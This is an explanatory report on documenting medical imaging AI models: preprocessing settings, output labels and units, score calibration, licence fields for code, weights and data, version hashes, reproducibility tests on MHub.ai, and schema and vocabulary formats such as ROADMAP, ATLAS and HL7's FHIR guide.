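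A user who knew only that the values should run from 0 to 1 could choose a different method, such as the common one of mapping the darkest voxel in the scan to 0 and the brightest to 1. If a scan ran from −1000 to 3000, the unenhanced spleen would then be 1,050/4,000, or 0.26. This input would match the record, even though the network has learned 0.26 as the value for water.

In a similar case, the organisers of an imaging competition announced an abdominal window with a width of 350 and a level (midpoint) of 40, which covers −135 to 215 Hounsfield units (HU). In the forum thread *[Question] windowing setting value of CT slice image*, babbu3682 (2023) complained that the images didn't match. The reply gave a width of 1400 and a level of −300 for the training images, which covers −1000 to 400 HU. The announced window applied only to the images that radiologists had looked at. On a scale from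 0 to 1, a spleen at 50 HU would be 0.53 in the first window and 0.75 in the second.

Spacing can differ between models that otherwise look interchangeable. NVIDIA's *Model Config* configures another spleen CT model with the same window as the MONAI model, but a 1 mm grid and patches of 160 × 160 × 160. A spleen 120 mm tall spans 120 voxels on that grid and 60 on the MONAI model's. If someone paired one model with the other's spacing, the spleen would be half or twice as tall in voxels as those in the model's training data. NVIDIA's older card, *clara_ct_seg_spleen_amp*, states the 1 mm resolution, but in a prose instruction for people who want to train the model.

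### Orientation and patches

DICOM coordinates increase towards the patient's left and back. In NIfTI, the file format that most research software uses, they increase towards the right and front. Conversion software therefore has to reverse both axes, and reversing only one produces a mirror image of the patient. The MONAI model's configuration specifies "RAS", which means the axes point right, anterior (to the front) and superior (to the head).

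Developers at a project week run by NA-MIC, a medical image computing community, had to change the orientation steps when they repackaged a whole-body CT model. Anyone would notice a mirrored spleen because it would appear on the liver's side of the body, but mirrored kidneys are easier to miss because they look much like ordinary kidneys.

On the MONAI model's grid, a patch of 96 × 96 × 96 voxels covers 144 × 144 × 192 mm, much less than an adult abdomen. The software slides the patch across the scan in overlapping steps and combines the results. *CT Spleen Segmentation*, a web demo of a related MONAI model, lists the input as a "3D CT image (96×96×96)" without mentioning patches, so a reader could easily conclude that the whole scan should be that size. Shrinking a 400 mm wide abdomen to 96 voxels would make each voxel 4.2 mm wide instead of 1.5 mm.

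The overlap between patches is also a setting. NVIDIA's configuration uses two values for the same model, a quarter and a half, depending on which program runs it. A scan measuring 400 mm in each direction is split into 27 patches with the first value and 64 with the second. The outlines may differ slightly where patches meet, so the record should include the overlap.

Separate entries for the scan, the preprocessing and the network's input would remove most of this confusion:

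```
"scan": {"format": "DICOM", "modality": "CT"},
"preprocessing": {
  "orientation": "RAS",
  "resampled_spacing_mm": [1.5, 1.5, 2.0],
  "window_hu": [-57, 164],
  "outside_window": "clip"
},
"network_input": {
  "value_range": [0, 1],
  "patch_voxels": [96, 96, 96]
}
```

If the configuration file already holds these values, it is best to generate this part of the record from that file, because a separately maintained copy could fall out of date.

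Nürnberg and colleagues supply a sample scan and a reference output with every model on MHub.ai, so users can also test their setup directly. The software reports a deviation if a new run's segmentation has a Dice score below 0.99 against the reference. This test should catch a flipped axis or a wrong window in the steps it runs, but it can't show whether the model is accurate on the hospital's own patients.

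### Segmentation labels

The spleen network returns two scores for each voxel, one for background and one for spleen. Software normally converts the scores into two numbers that add up to 1, then picks the larger. For example, scores of 1 for background and 3 for spleen become 0.12 and 0.88, so the software labels the voxel as spleen.

A record therefore has to describe the raw scores and the finished outline separately. MONAI's specification has an optional entry for the finished output, but the spleen record doesn't use it. The spleen record also calls its two-channel output a "segmentation", which the specification defines as a single channel of label numbers. MONAI's whole-body record has the same problem, as it lists 105 channels but a value range of 0 to 104, which would suit one channel of label numbers.

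Picking the channel with the largest score at each point in the image is wrong for models whose output regions overlap. MONAI's *BraTS MRI segmentation* describes a brain tumour model with three output channels, for the tumour core, the whole tumour and the enhancing tumour (the part that brightens after a contrast agent). The whole tumour includes the core, so software has to decide on each channel separately, and the record should include that instruction. The record does give a Dice score for each region (0.86 for the core, 0.90 for the whole tumour and 0.79 for the enhancing part), so readers can see which outline to trust least.

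The same record lists its four MRI inputs in two conflicting orders. The description gives T1, T1c, T2 and FLAIR, but the channel definitions put T1c first and T1 second. A user who followed the description would swap the images taken before and after the contrast agent. Results for the enhancing tumour would probably degrade most, because it shows up in the difference between those two images.

A field can also contain text left over from another model's record. In a 2024 version of the record for MONAI's *VISTA3D*, the task field read "Decathlon Spleen segmentation", although the model outlines more than a hundred structures, including the liver. A search of that field for liver models would have missed it.

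MONAI's documentation is inconsistent about whether label names are required. The specification requires a definition for every channel, but the table of bundle properties marks the output's channel definition as not required. It should be required, because label numbers can't be interpreted without it. Label 12 is the left adrenal gland in MONAI's whole-body record, but the right adrenal gland in the abdominal model covered by AMD's *Demo Inference Service*, where the left is label 13.

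If a hospital replaced one of these models with the other but kept the old label list, a mass in the left adrenal gland would appear in the report as a mass on the right. A surgeon would normally look at the scan before operating, but a program that tracks the gland's size from year to year might compare the left gland with the right one and report growth or shrinkage that never happened.

### Measurements and their units

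For a measurement, the record should give the unit, the plausible range and the method of calculation. A volume in millilitres depends on which grid's voxel size the software used. Suppose the spleen model marks 100,000 voxels on its own grid, with voxels of 1.5 × 1.5 × 2 mm (4.5 mm³). The volume is 450 ml, which is large for a spleen. If a program multiplied the same count by the voxel size of the original scan, say 0.8 × 0.8 × 5 mm (3.2 mm³), it would report 320 ml, making an enlarged spleen look much closer to normal.

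Confusing fractions with percentages causes similar errors. Nürnberg and colleagues point out that developers choose output scales arbitrarily, including whether 1 means 100 percent. MIMIR, the body MRI model, produces 72 measurements, including liver fat. If a model returned 0.12 for a liver with 12% fat and the hospital's software read that as a percentage, the liver would appear to have 0.12% fat. Doctors usually diagnose fatty liver from about 5%, so the software would miss a clear case.

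A plausible range helps to catch some mistakes. With a range of 50 to 2,000 ml for the spleen, software could flag a volume of 0.45, which someone probably recorded in litres. It wouldn't catch a volume wrongly given as 320 ml instead of 450 ml, since both are plausible.

### Probabilities and thresholds

A classifier usually returns a score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of disease only if the model is calibrated, which means that about 80% of patients who score 0.8 have the disease. People tend to read scores this way, but a model can rank patients very well without being calibrated.

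Like the predictive value, even a calibrated score depends on prevalence. If a hospital's patients differ from the developer's only in prevalence, the hospital can correct the odds:

local odds = score odds × (local prevalence odds / developer's prevalence odds).

A score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. If half of the developer's patients had the disease, their prevalence odds were 1. At a hospital where 1% of patients have it, the prevalence odds are 1/99, so the same score means odds of 4/99, or about a 4% chance of disease. This correction only works if the score was calibrated on the developer's patients, so the record also needs some evidence of calibration.

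The record should state the model's threshold, because people assume it is 0.5. Brown-Mulry and colleagues used a threshold of 0.10 for Lunit's mammography product, so a score of 0.15 counted as positive, but a clinician who saw only the score might well find it reassuring. The record should also state whether a score equal to the threshold counts as positive, and whether the score applies to one slice or the whole scan. If the model predicts a future event, the record should also state the period, such as two years for a cancer prediction.

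Some models also output an estimate of uncertainty. The spleen record lists none, and the 0.88 in the voxel example isn't a good substitute, because networks can assign high probabilities even on scans unlike any in their training data. If a model reports uncertainty, the record should define it. "210 ml ± 15" could mean that the volumes from five versions of the model differed by about 15 ml, or that the expert's volume was within 15 ml of the model's for 95% of test patients. A radiologist can use only the second to judge how far off the volume is likely to be.

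### Standard formats and codes for outputs

MONAI's tutorial saves the spleen outline as a DICOM segmentation object, a file that stores outlines with a description of each one and a link to the original scan. The description includes a readable label, a SNOMED code for the spleen, and the algorithm's name and version. The developers also put "not for clinical use" in the series description, so anyone who opens the outline without the model's record can still see the warning.

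Coded labels can record the side of the body separately from the organ. DICOM's *Refactor segment description, extend segment types and anatomy* (2012) proposed a modifier for the side, so that a left kidney could have the code for "kidney" plus the code for "left". A search for kidneys then finds both left and right ones, but software that ignores the modifier can't tell them apart. The codes can also be wrong, and another DICOM proposal was meant to correct the one for the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain.

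The DICOM Standards Committee's *Sup 243* (2024) added label maps, in which each voxel holds the number of one structure. Label maps suit a model with 104 separate organs and bones much better than 104 separate masks do, but they don't suit the brain tumour model, because its regions overlap.

Finding the right codes for a DICOM segmentation takes time and some knowledge of anatomy. SegDB, a lookup table that MHub.ai's models share, reduces this work. A developer can search for "heart", find the identifier `HEART`, and get a readable name, a display colour and the required codes. For a finding inside an organ, MHub's documentation shows two identifiers joined with a plus sign, as in `LIVER+NEOPLASM_MALIGNANT_PRIMARY` for a primary liver cancer.

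A plain name isn't enough to identify a model's output. In the documentation's example, a "lung" model might outline both lungs together, each lung, each lobe, or only the tumours inside them. Nürnberg and colleagues faced this problem when they compared three lung models with experts' outlines of the left and right lungs in 303 patients, because two of the models produced only lobes. All three used the same labels, so the team could merge the correct lobes into whole lungs and calculate comparable Dice scores.

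SegDB can't detect whether a developer has attached the wrong identifier to an output. If someone labels the right adrenal gland with the code for the left, every program that reads the file will repeat the mistake, and the official code will make it look more trustworthy. Someone still has to check a few results against the scans.

Anatomical codes also don't cover units or the permitted answers to a question, but radiology common data elements do. The Radiological Society of North America and the American College of Radiology publish them as short definitions, each with an identifier and either a unit or a list of allowed values. An element for a lung nodule's diameter might require millimetres, and one for its composition might allow only "solid", "part-solid" and "ground-glass". If two models use the same element, a hospital can put their results in the same database column. The element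 doesn't specify how each model arrived at its answer, so the record still has to give the threshold or measurement method.

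## Licence, source references and version

Even when a record describes a model's outputs perfectly, a hospital needs the licence fields to determine whether it may use the model, and the source and version fields to check whether the copy it downloaded is the one described.

### Code, weights and training data

A trained model has at least three parts that can be licensed: the code, the weights and the training data. The code prepares the scans and runs the network. The weights are the numbers that the network learned, usually in a separate file. Each part may have a different owner, and the owners can set different terms.

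Suppose a university releases a spleen model. Its code is under Apache-2.0, a permissive licence, so anyone may use, change or sell the code if they pass on the licence text and notices. The weights are under CC BY-NC, a Creative Commons licence that requires credit and forbids commercial use. The scans came from other hospitals, under an agreement that forbids passing them on.

| | Code | Weights | Training scans |
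|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | May use, change and share it | May run, retrain and share them for non-commercial work, with credit | Must ask the hospitals for a copy |
| Company | May build it into a product | Needs a separate licence from the university | Needs its own agreement with the hospitals |
| Hospital | May run and adapt it | May use them for non-commercial research; should ask before using them in paid care | Doesn't need them to run the model |

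If the record had only one licence field, the university would probably enter "Apache-2.0", the licence in its code repository. A company searching for permissively licensed models would then find this one and might build the weights into a product without permission. If the university entered the strictest licence instead, the record would not show that the company may use the code to train new weights on its own scans.

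The hospital's position is the least clear. A licence may define "non-commercial" by the type of user or by the purpose, so a public hospital that bills insurers could count as either commercial or non-commercial. The record can list a contact for this question, since it can't include a definite answer.

The agreement on the scans may also limit what the university can do with a model trained on them. So the data entry should cover trained models as well as copies of the scans:

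```
"licences": {
  "code": "Apache-2.0",
  "weights": "CC-BY-NC-4.0",
  "training_data": {
    "terms": "data use agreement",
    "may_redistribute": false,
    "may_release_trained_models": "non-commercial only"
  }
}
```

Existing formats mostly merge these entries. Hugging Face has one licence field for a model. A developer with unusual terms can enter "other" and add a name and a link, which a person can follow but a search filter can't interpret. MONAI requires a licence file that covers the configuration files and the weights together. But Modelhub, an earlier site for sharing models, linked to separate licences for the model, the sample data and the site itself, according to a NA-MIC project page.

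Another solution is a single licence for all the parts. The *OpenMDW License Agreement, version 1.0*, reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB, covers a model's architecture and parameters along with any data, documentation and software supplied with it. This works well if the developer owns everything in the package, but a university can't use it to license scans that belong to another hospital.

### TotalSegmentator's terms

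TotalSegmentator shows that even the weights may need more than one entry. The software offers many tasks, each with its own set of structures, and the terms depend on the task. The project page by Wasserthal and colleagues divides them like this:

| Terms | Examples of tasks |
|---|---|
| Free for any use | The main CT and MRI tasks, lung vessels, body outline, bleeding in the brain, hip implants |
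| Free licence for non-commercial use; paid licence for commercial use | Detailed heart chambers, limb bones, fat and muscle, vertebral bodies, face |

The department measuring spleens needs only the main CT task, so it can use the software freely. If it later wanted to measure muscle on the same scans, it would have to apply for a licence number and enter it in the software. A record with "Apache-2.0" in its only licence field would therefore be correct for the spleen measurements but not for the muscle measurements.

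The terms have also changed. In *TotalSegmentator v2*, a thread on the 3D Slicer forum, a participant explained that everything free in version 1 remained free in version 2, and listed four new tasks with restrictions. The restricted list has since grown. An older copy of the project page lists the coronary arteries as free for any use, but the developers later moved them to the licensed group. A licence entry therefore needs to state the version it applies to and the date someone last checked it.

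None of these licences makes TotalSegmentator a medical device. A software licence is the owner's permission to use the software, while regulatory clearance allows a company to market a product for a stated medical purpose. According to the project page, the main task is free for any use, but the software "is not a medical device and is not intended for clinical usage". Buying a commercial licence for the muscle task wouldn't change that. Clearance doesn't replace a licence either, since a hospital still has to pay for most cleared products. The record should keep regulatory status in its own field (the section on regulators covers the law).

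### Missing licences

The share of models with a licence depends on which models are counted. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found an explicit licence on 85% of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) found one on 73% of about 98,000 models. An earlier study of Hugging Face, cited in *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026), found a machine-readable licence on only 37.8% of models and 27.6% of datasets. Popular models seem to state a licence much more often than the rest, but this offers hospitals limited reassurance because specialised imaging models are rarely downloaded as often as popular chatbots.

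A missing licence doesn't mean that anyone may use the model. By default, copyright leaves those rights with the owner.

Even a stated licence may be incomplete. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, examined models, datasets and applications labelled with one of three permissive licences: MIT, Apache-2.0 or BSD-3-Clause. All three require people who redistribute a work to pass on the licence text and the copyright notice. The team checked whether there was anything to pass on:

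| | Number checked | Full licence text | Text and copyright notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets on Hugging Face | 1,015 | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Models on Hugging Face | 4,077 | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Applications on GitHub | 16,408 | 91.9% | 74.2% |

Large organisations did no better, as seven of 462 models and datasets from 15 prominent ones had both the licence text and the notice. The likely cause is the design of the sites. On Hugging Face, a developer picks a licence for the card and may never add the licence file that GitHub users expect to see among the code.

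These figures probably overstate the risk to a hospital that only runs a model on its own computers, because the licence conditions mainly concern redistribution. A company that ships the model inside a product has a more serious problem, since it must include a notice that the developer never wrote. The developer can easily fix this by storing the licence file beside the weights and naming the copyright holder in the record.

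### Conflicting licences

A complete licence can also conflict with the licences of the component parts. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) collected the licences of 364,917 datasets and 1.6 million models and followed the links between them. Of 79,667 links from a dataset to a model trained on it, 17.5% had conflicting licences. Of 362,424 links from a model to an application that used it, 35.5% had conflicting licences.

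The most common licence conflict between a dataset and a model involved "share-alike" data, whose licence requires derived works to carry the same terms, in a model with a permissive licence. The second most common was non-commercial data in a permissively licensed model, with 2,620 links. A company that filtered for permissive licences would find those models but not see the restriction. Relabelling the model may not help, because a model's licence cannot remove a restriction on its data.

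The rates depend heavily on the rules for what counts as a conflict. When the team applied another research group's rules to the same links, the rate for datasets and models fell from 17.5% to 1.4%, and with rules from an EU licensing tool it was 12.1%. It is also unsettled whether a dataset's licence binds a model trained on the data. In their 2026 paper, Jewitt and colleagues left the question open and pointed to conflicting US rulings on AI training. Given these uncertainties, the 17.5% is best read as the share of links that a lawyer should review.

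Some licence conflicts arise because a licence is missing. In *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026), which covers software built on language models, the most frequent conflicting pair of model and dataset was an Apache-2.0 model with a dataset that had no licence. This pair made up about a quarter of the conflicts between models and datasets.

In medical imaging, the best evidence concerns datasets. *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness* (Reinke, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 458 tasks from competitions held between 2018 and 2023. Researchers often later train models on data from such competitions. Only 59% of the tasks gave sufficiently detailed licence information, and 41% used an unambiguous licence. Among the 398 tasks whose terms were clear enough to assess, 80% had some inconsistency in licensing or access. That figure includes borderline cases,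 such as terms that were allowed but unclear, so it doesn't mean that 80% broke the law.

Only 40% of the peer-reviewed competitions used the licence that the conference chairs had approved, so a developer who copied the licence from the approved design document into a model's record would often have been wrong. It is safer to save a copy of the terms on the day of the download.

*Brain Imaging Foundation Models, Are We There Yet?* (2025) counted 146 brain imaging datasets. Of these, 82 allowed commercial use, 16 forbade it and 48 had no stated licence. A developer who combined ten of these datasets at random would almost certainly include at least one with no stated licence. The record should mark such a dataset as "no licence found".

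### Source fields

The source fields show where the model came from and whom to ask about it.

| Field | What to enter | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | The paper, and the model version it describes | Applying old results to a new model |
| Code repository | The address and the exact saved state of the code | Running code that has since changed |
| Weights location | A link to the file itself | Downloading the wrong file from a project page |
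| Persistent identifier | An identifier such as a DOI, for this release | Losing the model when a website moves |
| Training data | An identifier for every dataset, including those inside collections | Testing on scans the model has already seen |
| Contact | An address that several people read | Losing touch when one developer leaves |
| Funding | Who paid, and whether they sell the model | Missing a conflict of interest |

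A DOI is a permanent code for a document or file. If the file moves, its publisher updates the web address linked to the code, and old references still work. Ordinary web links break, so the ATLAS library checks its links (see the next section).

RSNA's *TotalSegmentator MRI* (2025), an ATLAS record, covers most of these fields. It gives separate links to an online tool, the model and the dataset. The dataset is on Zenodo, a research archive, but the model's link leads to the project's main page on GitHub, whose contents change. The record's date, 1 February 2025, is labelled only "Published", so it could be the date of the paper or of the weights. The record describes 80 structures, whereas an older copy of the project page lists 56 main classes for the MRI task. Each number may have been right for its version.

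Few models outside such curated libraries link to a paper. In the sample of about 98,000 Hugging Face models, 13.5% did. Even models with working links may lack usable instructions. When Nürnberg and colleagues packaged 30 published imaging models for MHub.ai, they found that 12 had complete documentation, nine had brief or incomplete documentation, and nine had none.

The training data field needs the most work because many datasets now contain other datasets. In *Dataset Collections*, Kirchhoff, Roy and colleagues (2026) searched 565,000 three-dimensional images from 1,034 public datasets and found at least 118,000 duplicate pairs, involving 65,000 images.

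The same scans can appear in several datasets under different names. The liver scan dataset LiTS also appears as MSD03, and it is part of two larger collections, CT-ORG and AbdomenCT-1K. A third collection, AbdomenAtlas 1.1, includes both of those. If a developer trains a model on LiTS and a hospital tests it on AbdomenAtlas 1.1, the test would include some of the training scans, but the hospital couldn't tell this from the names. Users can also miss licence terms this way, since each original dataset may have its own.

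Kirchhoff and colleagues compared images by perceptual hashing, which gives similar-looking images similar codes. This method can't find every copy, so they also propose a short metadata profile in which the maker of a collection lists its sources, known overlaps and any duplicates removed. A model record could link to that profile instead of repeating it.

### Version fields

*When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* is one of several recent papers to mention poor version control on Hugging Face. TotalSegmentator's own history shows what can go wrong without it. (*When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) draws on earlier studies for this point.) The original paper describes version 1, with 104 structures, while the main CT task in version 2 has 117, and the numbering changed:

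| Label | MONAI's model, trained on version 1 data | TotalSegmentator version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spleen | Spleen |
| 12 | Left adrenal gland | Upper lobe of the right lung |
| 104 | Urinary bladder | First right rib |

A department that measured only spleens could switch from one model to the other without noticing a difference, but if it then added the bladder using the old list, it would measure a rib instead.

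The record should include a change log, because a version number alone shows only that something changed. The log should describe what changed, especially whether the developer retrained the weights, renumbered the labels, altered the preprocessing or changed the licence. It should also state which performance results still apply. A short entry such as "Version 2.1: new weights; labels unchanged; Dice scores below are for 2.0" would prevent most mistakes. The record should also give the release date of the weights separately from that of the paper.

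Many models start from an existing one, called the base model. Hugging Face lets developers name the base model and state how the new one was derived from it, such as by fine-tuning (further training on other data) or quantization (storing the model with less precise numbers to save memory). Test results for the base model don't automatically apply to the new model, but the base model's licence and training data still matter, as with the chest X-ray encoder whose training images overlapped with a later test set. Developers named a base model for only 29.6% of the 1.9 million models in the 2026 licence audit, partly because some models have none, and named a training dataset for only 7.1%.

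Hugging Face also has a field that links an old model to its replacement. The link is useful as a notice, but a hospital shouldn't let software follow it automatically, because the hospital ran its local tests on the old version.

### A fingerprint for the weights

Developers sometimes replace a file without changing the version number. A hospital can detect this with a hash, a code that an algorithm such as SHA-256 calculates from the whole file. A SHA-256 hash has 64 characters. Changing a single number in the weights produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same one. The developer puts the hash in the record, and the hospital recalculates it after downloading the file. If the two match, the hospital has the file that the record describes.

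ONNX, a project that maintains a common file format for models, uses SHA-256 hashes in its model hub to tell apart versions of the same model. Its software can also recognise the same model on two hubs by its name and hash.

A record may need several fingerprints. A model with separate 1.5 mm and 3 mm versions, like TotalSegmentator, needs one for each:

```
"version": "2.1.0",
"weights_released": "2026-03-14",
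"base_model": null,
"weights": [
  {"file": "spleen_1.5mm.pt", "sha256": "9f2c...e1"},
  {"file": "spleen_3mm.pt",   "sha256": "47ab...0d"}
]
```

The codes here are invented and shortened. The fingerprint covers only the weights file. If someone changed the intensity window in the configuration, the weights would still match their fingerprint, but the outlines could be wrong. The configuration file should therefore have its own fingerprint.

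### MHub.ai's reproducibility test

A model with the same weights and settings can give different results if the surrounding software changes. Imaging models depend on dozens of libraries, and an update to any of them might alter how a scan is resampled. MHub.ai packages each model in a container, a bundle that holds the model and all the software it needs. A finished container stays the same, but the team occasionally rebuilds its containers, which can bring in newer libraries.

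Nürnberg and colleagues therefore run the sample-scan test from the previous section on every model before they publish a new build. It has five steps:

1. The test program downloads a sample scan, usually a real one from a public dataset, and a reference output that the same model produced earlier. Both are stored on Zenodo.
2. It runs the model on the sample.
3. It lists any missing or extra files and differences in file size.
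4. For a segmentation, it calculates the Dice score of each structure against the reference and flags any score below 0.99. For a table of predictions, it lists the values that differ.
5. It writes a report that people and software can both read.

All 30 models passed.

The limit of 0.99 is strict but still allows small differences in volume. If the reference marks *N* voxels as spleen and the new run misses *m* of them, the Dice score is 2(*N* − *m*)/(2*N* − *m*), which falls to 0.99 when *m* is about 2% of *N*. For the 450 ml spleen in the previous section, the new volume could be almost 9 ml smaller without a warning. That hardly matters for one measurement, but a study that tracks small changes over several years should keep the same build.

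Scoring each structure separately makes the test much more sensitive. If the new run outlined a 400,000-voxel liver perfectly but missed a 1,000-voxel adrenal gland entirely, the combined Dice score would still be 0.999, although the adrenal gland's own score would be 0.

A pass shows that the software gives nearly the same output as before on that sample. It doesn't show that the output is correct, because the model itself produced the reference. If the model missed half the spleen when the team made the reference, a new run that missed the same half would score 1. A wrong label would also pass if the new run repeated it. Measuring accuracy requires comparing the model's output with experts' outlines, as the team did in its study of three lung models.

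The sample is also small. If a library update affected only scans with thick slices and the sample had thin ones, the test would miss the effect. Nürnberg and colleagues acknowledge that the samples may not cover the full variety of patients and scans. But the test program also works with other data, so a department could save the model's outlines for twenty of its own scans, have a radiologist check them, and rerun the comparison after every update.

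## Schemas, shared vocabularies and automatic extraction

A program that searches model records for "CT" under `modality` will miss a model whose developer wrote "works on CAT scans" in free text. A schema prevents this by fixing the field names, which fields are required, the type of value each takes and, for some fields, the allowed values.

### How a schema checks a record

The record excerpts in earlier sections are in JSON, a text format for named values. JSON Schema is a standard way to write rules for such records. The rules for spleen models could start like this:

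```
"required": ["name", "modality", "outputs"],
"properties": {
  "name": {"type": "string"},
  "modality": {"enum": ["CT", "MR"]},
  "outputs": {"type": "array"},
  "slice_thickness_mm": {
    "type": "array",
    "items": {"type": "number"}
  }
}
```

Every record needs a name, a modality and a list of outputs, and the modality must be one of two codes. Slice thickness is optional, but a developer who gives it has to write a list of numbers. This record passes:

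```
"name": "Spleen model A",
"modality": "CT",
"outputs": ["spleen"],
"slice_thickness_mm": [1.0, 5.0]
```

This one fails:

```
"name": "Spleen model B",
"modality": "CAT scan",
"slice_thickness_mm": "1 to 5"
```

The checking program would report three errors in model B's record: `outputs` is missing, "CAT scan" isn't an allowed value, and the thickness is text instead of a list of numbers.

The developer of model B could remove the third error by deleting the slice thickness, since the field is optional. The record would then contain less information yet be closer to passing. A better schema would require the field but accept "unknown".

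Validation can also miss spelling mistakes in optional fields. If model A's developer typed `slice_thicknes_mm`, the program would treat it as an extra field, which JSON Schema allows unless the schema forbids it. MONAI deliberately allows extra fields, so any developer can add a slice thickness to a MONAI record. But one developer might call it `slice_thickness` and another `max_spacing`, and a search for one name would miss records that use the other.

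Lists of allowed values can be loose too. MONAI's specification names four modalities (MR, CT, US for ultrasound and EKG for heart tracings), but it also lets developers enter anything else, so "CAT scan" would be accepted. The default is "n/a". A listed value can also be wrong for the model, as in MONAI's example record for a CT spleen model, which gives the modality as "MR".

Schemas change, so a record should name the edition it follows. Otherwise, a new required field would make every older record look faulty. MONAI's worked example points to an edition from March 2022, and a published MONAI record points to one from July 2024.

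Nürnberg and colleagues explain that when a developer submits a model to MHub.ai through GitHub, software checks its metadata file, `meta.json`, against a public schema. The software then returns a report with links to the relevant documentation, so the developer can correct mistakes before the model appears on the site.

### One structure under several names

The small schema above accepts any text as an output. That is a problem for searching, because people have many names for the same part of the body. Suppose that a researcher wants CT models that outline the left upper lobe of the lung, and that a catalogue contains these five invented records:

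| Record | Text in the record | SegDB identifier |
|---|---|---|
| A | "Left upper lobe" | `LEFT_UPPER_LUNG_LOBE` |
| B | "LUL" | `LEFT_UPPER_LUNG_LOBE` |
| C | "lung_upper_lobe_left" | `LEFT_UPPER_LUNG_LOBE` |
| D | "Linker Oberlappen" (German) | `LEFT_UPPER_LUNG_LOBE` |
| E | "Lung tumours; unreliable if the left upper lobe has collapsed" | `LEFT_LUNG+TUMOR` |

A text search for "left upper lobe" returns A and E, missing three of the four suitable models and including one that outlines tumours. A search for the identifier returns A, B, C and D. The identifiers come from SegDB, MHub.ai's controlled vocabulary, which is a fixed list of terms with definitions and codes. Nürnberg and colleagues demonstrate their website with almost the same query. An extension for 3D Slicer also fetches the list of models, so users can pick and run one inside the viewer.

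An ontology not only lists terms but also records how they relate to each other, as Filice and Kahn (2021) explain in *Biomedical Ontologies to Guide AI Development in Radiology*. If it records that the left upper lobe is part of the left lung, a search for left lung models can also return lobe models. That would have helped in the comparison of three lung models on MHub.ai, where two produced only lobes. But the software would have to check that a model outlines every lobe on that side, since the upper lobe alone can't give the volume of the lung.

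Catalogues use different vocabularies. The ATLAS library tags its cards with codes from SNOMED and from RadLex, RSNA's list of radiology terms. Searching both ATLAS and a catalogue that uses SegDB's identifiers requires a table that links those identifiers to SNOMED and RadLex codes. SegDB's DICOM codes provide part of this table.

### Five formats compared

Besides MHub.ai, MONAI and ATLAS, two formats cover clinical AI of all kinds: the CHAI card and *AI Transparency on FHIR*. The second is a guide from HL7, the organisation behind FHIR, a widely used standard for exchanging health records.

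The table shows how each format handles eight kinds of information. "Required" and "optional" are used where the format's rules or its published records show which applies. "Free text" means developers write the information as prose, often inside a broader field, and "absent" means the format has no place for it.

| Field | MHub.ai | MONAI | ATLAS | CHAI card | HL7 (ballot version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
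| Intended use | Free text | Optional | Optional | Free text | Absent |
| Modality | Optional | Required | Free text or code | Free text | Absent |
| Slice thickness | Optional | Absent | Free text | Free text | Absent |
| Contrast | Optional | Absent | Free text | Free text | Absent |
| Output labels | Optional | Required | Free text, with codes | Free text | Absent |
| Training or test data | Free text | Optional | Separate dataset card | Free text | Absent |
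| Performance | Free text | Absent | Optional | Free text | Absent |
| Limitations | Free text | Absent | Free text | Free text | Absent |

None of the five requires developers to report slice thickness or contrast. Only MHub.ai has separate fields for the two, and Nürnberg and colleagues describe both as optional. A filter for slice thickness would have to either exclude models with a blank field or include them with the suitable ones.

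MONAI's schema has stricter requirements for technical details about the network than for the information its users need. A record must include the version of the PyTorch software library to be valid, but it can omit the intended use. The worked example reports a mean Dice score in a field called `eval_metrics`, which the specification lists as neither required nor optional, so a record without it would still pass validation.

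A free-text field can still hold better information than a structured one. Aidoc's CHAI card gives a range of slice thicknesses in free text, for example, while MHub.ai's structured field gives only a maximum. But a program has to find the numbers in a sentence. CHAI's *Applied Model Card Template Only* (2024) divides performance into usefulness, fairness and safety. For each, the vendor gives the goal, the result, an interpretation, the type of test, the test data and a justification of the method. The template has no separate entries for the threshold or the confidence interval, so two properly completed cards could still be hard to compare.

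### ROADMAP and the growth of ATLAS

ROADMAP, the Radiology Ontology of AI Datasets, Models and Projects, is RSNA's vocabulary for describing a model's record. It defines the attributes of models and datasets and the values they can take (*ROADMAP*, 2026). RadLex and SNOMED name organs, diseases and procedures, but neither was built to describe a model's record.

ROADMAP has three top-level classes: model, dataset and project, where a project groups several models or datasets. These have narrower subclasses. For example, an external testing dataset is a kind of testing dataset, which is a kind of dataset. ROADMAP calls the other two kinds of dataset training and optimisation datasets, which avoids the confusing word "validation". The split between intended, out-of-scope and excluded uses also comes from ROADMAP. A record can refer to radiology common data elements for the model's inputs and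 outputs.

ROADMAP had 3,457 classes in April 2025, according to Suri's *A Radiology Ontology for AI Datasets* (2025). The version published in March 2026 had 514, of which 343 had definitions. It relies on outside vocabularies for medical terms, which may explain some of the drop. It includes the 207 performance metrics that Gonzales and colleagues defined, sorted under 18 criteria. By May 2026 the total had risen to 647 classes, all but one with a definition (RSNA, *Radiology Ontology of AI Datasets, Models and Projects*, 2026). That release added metrics and Chinese labels. Its version field is set to "unknown", so anyone who cites it has to use the date.

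ATLAS stores records that use these terms. RSNA launched it in November 2025, and by December it had cards for 70 models and 77 datasets. By March 2026 it had more than 230 cards in 31 subspecialties, according to RSNA. It has grown quickly for a curated library but still covers a small share of published models.

A card goes through several steps before publication, which RSNA lists in the ATLAS documentation:

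1. The developer fills in a web form, or uses an AI tool that drafts the card from an existing document.
2. Software checks the card against the JSON schema and tests whether its links work.
3. A radiologist reviews it.
4. The card receives a DOI, and ATLAS indexes it by name and code.

After that, people can find it on the website, and programs can retrieve it as JSON. The link check detects dead addresses, but it can't determine whether a working link leads to the model, its paper or something else.

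### HL7's guide

The HL7 guide instead lets software mark a model's output in a patient's record as AI-generated and trace it to the model, and from there to the model card. For example, a doctor at another hospital who reads a spleen volume in the record a year later could see that a model produced it and look up that model's card.

HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR* (2025), an early draft, had five optional fields for the card itself: an identifier, a name, a description, a type and a link to the data the model had produced. The type could be the learning method, the kind of machine learning or the modality, so a program reading the field couldn't determine which of the three it contained.

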